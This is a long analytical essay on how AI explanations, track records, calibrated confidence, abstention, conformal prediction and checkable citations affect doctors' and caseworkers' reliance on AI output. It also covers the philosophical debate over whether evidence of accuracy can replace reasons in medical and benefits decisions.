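Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when it is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same share as those who saw a short answer. If they were checking each step, one might expect them to follow right diagnoses less often when the reasoning was faulty, but they did not. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have done better than the short answer because GPT-4 was right more often and radiologists accepted more of its right answers.

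The list of five did badly, even though doctors commonly consider several possible diagnoses. One explanation suggested in the paper is that a long list looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other diagnoses. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found a benefit when ChatGPT-5 commented on every option in a law school admission question, but the right answer was always among those options. GPT-4's list left out the right diagnosis in four of the 20 cases, so a radiologist who chose from the list in those cases was bound to be wrong.

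GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those that saw its output. In this experiment, doctors would have made fewer mistakes by always copying the AI than by using their own judgement, although they would have caught none of its errors.

### Why the results differ

Expertise probably explains part of the difference between the lay people and the doctors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This account fits the radiologists well, since they were working in their own field and rejected most wrong diagnoses unless they saw the list. It fits the primary care physicians less well, because the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

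People who know more also have more accuracy to lose when wrong advice comes with an explanation. Among Khanna and colleagues' students, the most accurate quarter put 25.5% of their points on the right drug after wrong advice without an explanation, and 15.5% after wrong advice with one. For the least accurate quarter, the figures were 9.2% and 6.6%. The better students remained more accurate in both conditions, but explanations reduced their accuracy more. A hospital should therefore not assume that its best doctors are immune to convincing explanations, or treat unchanged accuracy as proof that doctors are resisting errors.

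Accuracy after wrong advice will tend to look worse in tasks with more possible answers, even if people reject the advice equally often. Anyone who rejected a wrong answer about a mole automatically gave the right one, but a physician who typed in a diagnosis could reject the AI's answer and still enter any of hundreds of other wrong ones. The radiology experiment avoids this problem by reporting how often people followed the AI, though participants did not give their own diagnosis first.

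The differences also depend on whether the reader can check the part of the explanation that matters. One of the drug cases concerned a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The explanation repeated his test results accurately and said that doctors should give statins priority in patients at such high risk. A student can check the test results against the case, but the answer depends on whether his triglycerides are high enough to need treatment first. A student who does not already know the guidelines cannot determine that from the explanation. But a radiologist who reads that a scan shows several masses in the liver can look for them, and she knows from her training what else could cause them.

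### What vignettes leave out

A doctor seeing a real patient can ask questions, examine the patient, order another test or consult a colleague. These steps may reveal an AI error that nobody could have found in a vignette. For instance, the doctor treating the man with the shadow on his lung could ask for an old scan and see that the shadow has not changed for years. The physicians in the skin experiment saw only a photograph, without even the patient's age, so their accuracy of 11.5% is weak evidence of how well they diagnose people in their own clinics.

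Over-reliance may also be worse in clinical practice. The radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with no time limit, whereas a doctor at the end of a long shift may not read a 190-word explanation. A doctor who uses a system for months may learn where it fails, but only if she finds out which diagnoses were wrong. She may also stop checking after a long run of correct answers. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure either effect.

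An average accuracy score also gives every error the same weight, even though some errors are more harmful than others. Mistaking melanoma for a mole can be fatal, while the opposite mistake may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the harm that wrong diagnoses might cause.

The AI systems were also dated. All three recent experiments took their explanations from versions of GPT-4, and newer models make fewer mistakes on medical questions. Wrong advice should be rarer now, but these experiments cannot show whether doctors would be better or worse at spotting it. The remaining errors may be harder to see, and the explanations may be more persuasive.

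Evidence from actual care is scarce. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI used with scans at the patient's side. Fifteen did not mention explanations, two showed them to users, and none tested whether they changed a clinical decision. Testing this would require a trial that gives some doctors explanations and others only the AI's answer, records what each doctor thought before and after seeing the AI's output, and follows the patients until the correct diagnosis is known.

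## Choosing a justification that tracks reliability

In most of these experiments, explanations led people to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Before showing a justification to its staff, an authority or hospital can check for this weakness by running the AI on cases with known answers and counting how often the justification appears when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

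### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians call the ratio between these two rates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of right answers that have the justification ÷ share of wrong answers that have it

Multiplying the initial odds that the AI is right by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the justification. An AI that is right in 80% of cases starts with odds of 4 to 1. If it writes an equally fluent explanation whether it is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the chance that its answer is right stays at 80%.

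Suppose instead that the AI shows a "high confidence" flag on 70% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The ratio is 3.5, so the flag raises the odds to 14, or 93%. A missing flag is informative too. Its ratio is 30% ÷ 80% = 0.375, which lowers the odds to 1.5, or 60%. The same figures for 100 answers are:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 56 | 4 | 93% |
| No flag | 24 | 16 | 60% |
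| All answers | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A caseworker who checks only the 40 answers without a flag will see 16 of the 20 errors. She will miss the other four because the flags on those answers give her a reason not to check them.

### Track records

The statement that specialists agreed with the system on 92 of every 100 comparable claims is the same for every claim in that group. Its likelihood ratio within the group is therefore 1, and a caseworker cannot use it to identify the eight claims that specialists would dispute. But a track record supplies the starting odds, without which the other justifications are hard to interpret. The flag with a ratio of 3.5 raises the probability that the AI is right to 93% if the AI is right in 80% of cases overall, but only to 78% if it is right in half of them.

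A track record can mislead if the sample is small. If the specialists reviewed 100 claims, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 85% to 96%. With 1,000 claims, the range narrows to about 90% to 94%. The specialists also need to judge the claims without seeing the system's scores, or they may agree with the system for the same reasons caseworkers do.

An average can also hide a group that the system handles badly. Suppose ten of the 100 claims came from people with lung disease, and the specialists agreed with the system on six of them. The agreement rate is 96% for everyone else and 60% for people like the claimant, but a letter quoting the overall rate of 92% would still be truthful. With only ten claims, her group's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. A narrower group makes the cases more comparable but the estimate less certain, and no formula determines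 which group is the right one.

Track records also go out of date when the authority redesigns its form, the mix of claimants changes, or the supplier replaces the model. A newer model is not always more reliable in the respect that matters. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 produced false citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

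### Calibrated confidence

A calibrated confidence score works like the flag, but with more than two levels. If the AI is right in 80% of cases overall, an answer at 95% confidence has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, compared with 4 to 1 for the average answer. The score's likelihood ratio is therefore 19 ÷ 4, or 4.75. An answer at 80% confidence has a ratio of 1, so a system that reports 80% every time adds no information beyond its track record.

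Confidence scores can also vary with little relation to accuracy. In the experiment with medical students in Wuhan, high confidence from GPT-4o had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, meaning it raised the odds that an answer was correct by about 5%.

Decision models, a new type of system, return a probability for each option and write no text. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. According to early tests that Demir cites, such models often overstate the probability of the answer they rank highest, and their calibration shifts with the wording of the question. Jev can assign a high probability to an answer even when the input contains nothing relevant to it. An authority therefore has to test calibration on its own files, with the prompts it will use.

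Good probabilities still help only if people use them. Cohen and colleagues showed some students ChatGPT-5's probability for each answer to law school admission questions. These students were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. On visual puzzles, students who saw another model's probabilities were the most accurate group, at 60.5%, and rated this form of help the clearest. However, the differences in accuracy between the groups with AI help could be due to chance.

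The researchers then applied a simple rule to the same puzzle answers, taking the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise keeping the student's. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, so the probabilities seem to have contained information that the students did not use. All of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers (95.0%, compared with 75.8% for the students). The rule corrected fewer of the AI's errors than the students had (31.2% compared with 37.5%), which offset part of the gain. The researchers did this analysis after collecting the answers, so the rule needs to be tested on new ones.

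### Abstention

A system can also abstain when its confidence is too low. If the AI in the first example withheld its 40 unflagged answers, it would be right on 56 of the 60 it gave. A person would have to decide the other 40 cases, including 24 that the AI would have got right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong decision is than an unnecessary review.

Demir tested abstention with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose that case's holding from five options or answer that none was right. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Language models that generate text still chose a holding for 38% to 86% of these passages, while Jev did so for 30%. However, Jev also abstained on 26% of the passages for which the correct holding was available, compared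 with less than 8% for every text-generating model.

These figures give real likelihood ratios. Jev abstained on 70% of the passages without a correct holding on the list and 26% of those with one, so it was about 2.7 times as likely to abstain when the correct holding was missing. It was about 2.5 times as likely to choose a holding when the correct one was listed (74% ÷ 30%). For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the text-generating models, that second ratio was at least 2.4. An answer from either model would therefore tell a lawyer about as much about whether the correct holding was listed, even though Jev abstained on many more passages. Either model can still choose the wrong holding when the right one is available.

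Requiring two models to agree was more effective. When Demir accepted a text-generating model's answer only if a decision model had chosen the same option, the number of wrong citations halved, though more passages went to a person for review. In the used-car experiment, agreement between two verdicts from the same model was no evidence that the verdicts were reliable. Separate models can also make the same mistake. In one of Demir's examples, all six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding.

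Abstention also seems to be difficult in medicine. Demir cites a recent test of medical questions in which most models struggled to recognise that the correct answer was missing.

The best-known measure of abstention in current language models is AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis (2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers, because a test that counts only right answers rewards guessing. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on the questions it cannot answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

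The hallucination rate can change quickly between versions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. If each model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, Sol would answer 46 of the others wrongly, so 52% of its answers would be right. Astra would answer about 26 wrongly, so 66% of its answers would be right.

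A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model is useful, because the model may also decline questions that it could have answered.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of answers and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing the method in the 1990s. A hospital could use it as follows:

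1. It collects scans with known diagnoses that the system did not see in training. For each scan, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the true diagnosis.
2. It chooses a miss rate α that it can tolerate, such as 10%. It ranks the *n* error scores from smallest to largest and finds the score *q* at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scans, this is the 90th score.
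3. For each new scan, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. The man with the shadow on his lung has an 80% probability of cancer and a 20% probability of a scar, so his list contains both. A patient with probabilities of 95% and 5% gets a list with only cancer on it. The guarantee is:

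P(the list contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the new scan to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which means their order carries no information. The new scan's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. The system does not have to be calibrated or even accurate, because a poor system can meet the guarantee by giving long lists. But the guarantee can fail if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

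The 90% is an average over patients. If one patient in ten has scarred lungs, and the lists contain the true diagnosis for 45% of those patients and 95% of patients with otherwise clear lungs, the average is 90%. The hospital can calculate a separate *q* for patients with scarred lungs if it has enough of their scans, but it cannot do the same for each individual. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, when patients' features vary continuously, a method for predicting a number must give infinitely wide ranges to guarantee 90% for every individual without assumptions about the data.

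The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the lists with one diagnosis, which doctors would most like to act on. Suppose cancer and scar are the only possibilities, and 60 of 100 patients get a list with one diagnosis while 40 get a list with both. A list with both cannot be wrong, so all ten misses permitted by 90% coverage could fall among the 60. A single diagnosis would then be right only 83% of the time, though the hospital could still truthfully advertise 90% coverage. If the system's preferred diagnosis is right for 80 of the 100 patients, a single diagnosis has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

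### Reasons the reader can check

The reader has to take all these figures on trust. But if the system cites a line in the physiotherapist's report, quotes a rule or sets out a calculation, the caseworker can check it against the file or the statute. A wrong answer may look as well supported as a right one until someone checks, so the result of the check, rather than the apparent support, usually tracks reliability.

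*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In the paper's example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that explanations let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others, people working with the AI did not do better, and in the remaining three they did better even without explanations. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations were verifiable, so the list illustrates their theory better than it tests it.

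They also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this use of explanations. That is true for the maze, because a path is valid no matter how the AI found it, but not for a court that wants to know whether the claimant's nationality influenced the refusal.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test whether people check explanations when checking is easy. Their five studies included 731 people. The AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall.

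The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, but not clearly in the small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation, even though they described the same path. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

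A caseworker with a long medical file, like someone facing a large maze, needs an explanation she can check quickly. "See medical records" hardly helps her, but she can check a reference to a particular line in seconds. Unlike a valid path through a maze with only one exit, though, an accurate citation doesn't prove that the answer is right. A wrong refusal can cite an accurate report that the claimant once walked 300 metres, if that happened on an unusually good day. Some answers, such as a prediction that a borrower will stop paying, cannot be checked at all when the decision is made.

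Similar past cases may not help a doctor reject a wrong AI diagnosis, even though they look like something she can check. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed 69 physicians chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis. For some X-rays, the physicians also saw four images in which other physicians had confirmed the same disease. When the AI was right, the physicians were right 69% of the time with these images and 64% with only the AI's diagnosis, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, they were right 27% of the time with or without the images. A system that mistakes a scar for cancer will retrieve real images of cancer, which the scar may resemble.

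### Newer tests with sources

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared checkable sources with an AI explanation. They gave 162 people 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to each answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

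The paper reports each group's overall accuracy and the share of all answers it accepted. Combining the two gives the rates in the middle columns:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 89% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 91% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 79% | 25 seconds |

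People were eight seconds faster with the explanation than with the passages, but they accepted three times the share of wrong answers. Reviewers who saw the passages were about 4.4 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, compared with 1.6 times for those who saw the explanation. A letter saying that a member of staff has reviewed the decision could therefore mean much more from an office that shows reviewers the passages than from one that shows them the explanation.

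The study's design probably made the explanations look worse than they had to. The researchers asked the language model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants who believed this had good reason to trust the explanations. The passages had limits too. For answers that summarised or combined several points, people who could open the full article seemed to do best, though their lead over those who saw the passages could be due to chance.

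Users usually don't open the sources chatbots give them, which limits their effect. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of several chatbots clicked on or hovered over references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT users clicked on them about 12% of the time. Even so, people in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on wrong answers when sources were present.

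Putting the source text beside the answer seems to help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim. That share was 55% to 57% among people who also saw a written explanation and 83% among those who did not. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no clear difference between people who saw an explanation and people who did not. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself helped.

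### When a source is real but does not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision. Looking up a citation answers only the first. Demir cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving false AI output. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

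The error can be subtle. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about Canadian case law, describes an answer that confused the minority opinion in *Vavilov* with the majority's binding one, so the words were in a real case but were not the law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an AI answer that cites a real American court rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule sets that deadline for most civil cases, but people suing the federal government get 60 days. A benefit claimant could read the rule, find the 30 days and give up an appeal she could still bring.

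Medical citations have the same problem. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of seven language models in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers to medical questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test using biomedical research questions, found that nearly all of the models' citations were real, but the best-performing model's cited papers fully supported only 41% of its claims. Other language models judged this support from titles and abstracts, so the test may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. The test also found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer. If that is right, a bad citation shows that the reader cannot rely on the source, but it is little evidence that the answer is wrong.

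Exact quotations make claims easier to check, but a genuine quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 language models 222 clinical questions and told them to support every claim with words copied from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

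Most of the unsupported claims did have support in the guidelines. When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, they could fully support 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims. The model had usually quoted too little. For example, it might recommend a drug for a particular group of patients and quote a sentence that mentions the drug but not the group. A doctor who sees the familiar drug name in the quotation may not notice that the group is missing.

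### Arguments for and against

A system can also give the strongest arguments for and against its own answer, as opposing lawyers do for a judge. These arguments track reliability only if the argument against a wrong answer tends to look stronger than the argument against a right one. If a language model can argue either side equally well, its arguments give the reader no reason to prefer one side.

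The method works better when the opposing argument points to something the reader can check. For the man with the shadow on his lung, the argument for cancer might be based on the ragged edge. The opposing argument might be that tuberculosis also leaves ragged scars and that an older scan would show whether the shadow has grown. The doctor can then look for that scan, whereas "the finding may be benign" is just as true but gives her nothing to check.

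The evidence is weak. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the difference could be due to chance. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants whose explanations pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted used 32% of the wrong verdicts, while those who saw no explanation used 36%. This difference could also be due to chance, and some participants found the explanations contradictory and confusing. A model that always produces an objection may also make readers doubt right answers, so an authority would have to measure both how often readers accept wrong answers and how often they doubt right ones.

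### The justifications compared

The table assumes that someone has tested each justification on cases like the one at hand.

| Justification | What it tells the reader about the system | What it tells her about this case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent explanation | Very little | Very little, unless she can check it | Almost nothing to produce, but it may increase over-reliance |
| Track record | How often it is right on cases of this kind | Only the starting odds | A large enough sample of cases with known answers, and new tests when the system or the cases change |
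| Calibrated confidence | Whether its stated probabilities match its accuracy | How likely this answer is to be right | Tests of calibration, and staff who know how to use probabilities |
| Abstention | How often it answers when it should refer the case | That its confidence was high enough to answer | Staff time for referred cases, including some that the AI would have got right |
| Conformal prediction | How often its lists contain the right answer, on average | Which answers it has not ruled out | Recent cases with known answers, and some lists too long to be useful |
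| Checkable reasons | Little from one case, though repeated failures reveal a fault | Whether the cited fact, rule or calculation is correct and supports the answer | The reader's time, and often expert knowledge |
| Arguments for and against | Very little | What might be wrong with the answer and where to look | More reading, and possibly more doubt about right answers |

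## Whether evidence of accuracy can replace reasons

A track record or a calibrated probability can show that an AI system is probably right without giving any reason for its answer. Some philosophers and doctors think this is enough to justify relying on the system, at least in medicine. Others think institutions owe people reasons however accurate their systems are.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

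In 2019, the philosopher Alex London made an influential case for relying on evidence of accuracy. He argued that engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand nearly all the relevant causes, but that doctors often lack this understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and when they did have a theory, acting on it sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

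London concludes that a well-tested result deserves more trust than a plausible explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. He would limit each system to the tasks researchers have tested it on, and keep auditing it.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote London's verdict that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice", and reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be one too. An accurate system does not make patients healthier if doctors ignore it, and experts are especially prone to reject advice from systems that seem opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good. Only a trial could settle whether it does, and London also asks for trials.

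*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) identifies a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin always works the same way, but an AI system's reliability depends on where and when people use it. Suppose a toxic factory makes cancers more severe in one district, and a system learns to treat the district's postcode as a sign of severity. After the factory closes, the system will overrate the danger to patients who live there. Some will have unnecessary surgery, and nobody will notice, because doctors cannot tell whether a tumour they have removed would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the error.

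### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the system usually gives trustworthy results, even if nobody can explain how. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known answers, checks that results hold when the model's assumptions change, the system's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a later version that adds public debate and other practices through which outsiders can challenge a claim of reliability.

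Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot justify trust in a system. A heat map comes from a second algorithm, which is usually opaque too. The doctor needs a reason to trust that algorithm, and explaining it would raise the same problem again. This is a good argument against untested explanations, but testers can check explanations against the system. An explanation method can therefore have its own record of reliability, and a reliabilist then has no reason to reject it.

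### Warnings about false reassurance

Babic, Gerke and colleagues side with London in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), arguing that post-hoc explanations offer only "ersatz understanding". These explanations often come from a simple model that imitates the complex one. The imitation is imperfect (otherwise the hospital could use the simple model instead), so doctors may feel that they understand the system when they do not. Changing a few pixels of an image may also change the explanation completely. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators test how well devices perform when their intended users operate them.

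Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly warn in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanation methods cannot help a doctor decide about one patient, because the doctor cannot tell whether the explanation of that patient's result is sensible. They think these methods can still help people study a system's general behaviour.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this argument applies mainly to images. With health records, a clinician who learns that a patient's glucose level raised the estimated risk can judge whether the link makes sense. They also deny that one must choose between testing and explaining a model. A developer who sees that a model relies on something medically implausible may discard the model before paying for a trial.

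These warnings apply neither to reasons that a caseworker works out for herself nor to a model that people can read directly.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions often do not have to choose between accuracy and understanding. When the data consist of meaningful entries, such as age or number of prescriptions, a simple model can often be as accurate as a complex one. Her best-known example is a model that uses a few rules about age, sex and past offences to predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret tool in the *Loomis* case. Hatherley and colleagues report that she also claims readable models can end up more accurate, because developers can see what went wrong and process the data better next time. She would allow opaque systems in high-stakes decisions only when no readable model is as accurate.

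Her argument is weaker for scans and genetic sequences, where Babic and colleagues expect simpler models to lose accuracy. London adds that being able to read a rule may lead people to misuse it. In the pneumonia project, the rule about asthma correctly predicted who would die under normal care and was dangerous only if used to decide who needed care.

A benefit file consists mostly of meaningful entries, so Rudin's argument applies well to it. An authority that used a readable points system could tell the claimant exactly why she scored 31, but it would still have to explain why hospital admissions are relevant to her ability to walk.

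### What people need from the rules that govern them

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who defended a right to explanation in 2022, argues that explanations are valuable whether or not they make decisions more accurate. Her premise is that people have a strong interest in being able to look after themselves within the institutions that control their jobs, credit and benefits. To do so, they must know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and understand decisions afterwards so that they can correct mistakes and hold someone responsible. For example, a claimant who does not know that the authority counts hospital admissions cannot explain that her doctor treats her at home to keep her out of hospital.

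The best reply is that people who know the rules may exploit them. If a night in hospital adds 24 points, some claimants will try to get admitted. But this objection is strongest against rules that award points for a proxy instead of the condition the statute sets. Telling people that the test is whether they can walk 50 metres gives them much less to exploit, although some might lie.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that authorities owe explanations mainly to the political community. He holds that power over other people threatens their freedom and equality even when officials use it well. Those who govern must therefore also follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation, and a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they meet both requirements. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter wardens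 in secret and keeps no record. Nobody can check whether a warden's order is genuine, so he thinks the wardens have no authority, however sensible their orders are.

Lazar's main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent debt notices to people who had received benefits. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits with no other income would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. In 2019 the government conceded in court that such averaging could not by itself establish a debt. Either an explanation of the rule or a test of accuracy would expose the fault, so the case does not help settle whether evidence of accuracy can replace reasons. An accurate system that used nationality as a factor would be a better example for Lazar, because a test of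 accuracy could fail to reveal what was wrong with it.

Lazar accepts that a patient would prefer an unexplained treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. He points out that researchers can test treatments in trials, that patients have good reason to trust their doctors in a well-run health system, and that doctors and patients usually want the same thing. A benefits authority under pressure to save money, by contrast, may not want what the claimant wants.

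An authority could satisfy his argument by explaining the whole decision system when asked, without writing to the claimant about her own claim. Vredenburgh's argument, by contrast, supports sending her an individual letter.

### Testing both kinds of evidence against the purposes of reasons

*The Case Against Explainability* examines whether AI explanations given to the people affected by a decision can serve the functions that reasons serve in law. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four such functions and conclude that AI explanations serve only one of them well, the last in the table below. The middle column gives their view, and the last column considers whether an accuracy figure serves each function.

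| Function of reasons | AI explanation | Accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the decision | Little effect, since a prediction algorithm does not reconsider | Some effect, if the authority fixes or abandons a poor system |
| Helping the person contest it | Weak, since lay people may not understand it and the organisation may have a motive to mislead | Useful against the system as a whole, but not against one refusal |
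| Respecting people as capable of reasoning | Doubtful | Weak, since it says nothing about the individual |
| Strengthening the decision-maker's authority | Strong, even when the output is wrong | Strong, but deserved only if the figure is sound and relevant |

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider success at the last function dangerous. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a 2017 survey that found researchers were increasingly studying how explanations persuade users and less often how they make systems transparent.

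### A wrong refusal by an accurate system

Suppose a system that decides 95% of claims correctly has wrongly refused the claimant with lung disease. The 95% figure doesn't measure how likely a refusal is to be wrong. If the system decides 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 are valid, it makes 500 errors. If 100 of these are wrong refusals and 400 are wrong awards, it refuses 1,700 claims, about 6% of them wrongly. If all 500 are wrong refusals, it refuses 2,500 claims, 20% of them wrongly.

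The claimant should therefore ask for the error rate among refusals. A rate of 20% would not show that she is one of the 500, but it would help her lawyer decide whether to take the case and might persuade a court to examine the system.

She could try to show this with new evidence. At a 20% error rate, the odds are 4 to 1 that her refusal is right. Suppose her specialist writes a letter, and such letters are six times as likely to exist when a claim is valid as when it is not. The odds are then 6 to 4 that the refusal is wrong, a 60% chance. But this calculation holds only if the system had not already used the same information, and she cannot tell from the accuracy figure whether it had.

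A stated reason gives her something specific to answer. If the letter says that a physiotherapist saw her walk 300 metres in March, she can reply that her lungs got much worse in June, without having to prove anything about the other 9,999 claims.

However, stated grounds correct mistakes only when people use them. Suppose the authority replaced the system with caseworkers who always gave honest reasons but were right about only 88% of claims. Errors would rise from 500 to 1,200, and challenges would have to correct more than 700 of them for the caseworkers to end up with fewer. That is unlikely, because many people do not appeal and almost nobody appeals against an award. If only the number of errors mattered, this comparison would favor London's side. But the authority can keep the accurate system and require caseworkers to establish a ground before they refuse anyone. They would have to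 do this for only 1,700 to 2,500 of the 10,000 claims.

### Choosing the comparison group

Even the error rate depends on which other people the authority compares the claimant with. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The claimant belongs to all four of these groups, and the system has a different record for each:

| Group | Claims checked | System was right |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 10,000 | 95% |
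| People with part-time jobs | 900 | 97% |
| People with lung disease | 400 | 85% |
| People with lung disease and part-time jobs | 20 | 70% |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. The last group is too small for that, because its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. That leaves part-time workers and people with lung disease. Neither group contains the other, so his advice gives no way to choose between 97% and 85%.

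Someone has to argue that one of these features matters more. For example, breathlessness varies from day to day, so a form that a claimant fills in on a good day may mislead the system, while a part-time job probably has no such effect. That is a reason to use the 85% figure. Evidence of accuracy therefore cannot entirely replace reasons, because people need reasons to decide which evidence applies.

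### Judging a person by group statistics

Some people object to using such figures against an individual at all. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the ticket price. There is a 50.1% chance that he did not pay, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet it seems wrong to hold him liable. One explanation is that the evidence would be the same if he had paid.

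The 95% figure has this defect because it would be the same whether or not the claimant could walk 50 metres. Her score is better evidence because it might have been different if her medical records had been different.

Schauer argued in a 2003 book that evidence about individuals rests on generalisations too. A court believes an eyewitness partly because eyewitnesses are often right. The physiotherapist's report counts against the claimant only because people who can walk 300 metres one day can usually do so on others. Schauer is right that no clean line separates the two kinds of evidence. But some evidence depends much more than other evidence on what is true of the individual. The physiotherapist would probably have written a different report if the claimant had been unable to walk, whereas the claimant might have had no hospital admission either way.

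### Facts, rules and values

Measuring accuracy requires a right answer to compare with the system's. For example, a shadow on a lung scan either is cancer or is not, and a biopsy will usually settle the question. If a system reads such scans better than any available doctor, that is a good reason to believe it, even without an explanation.

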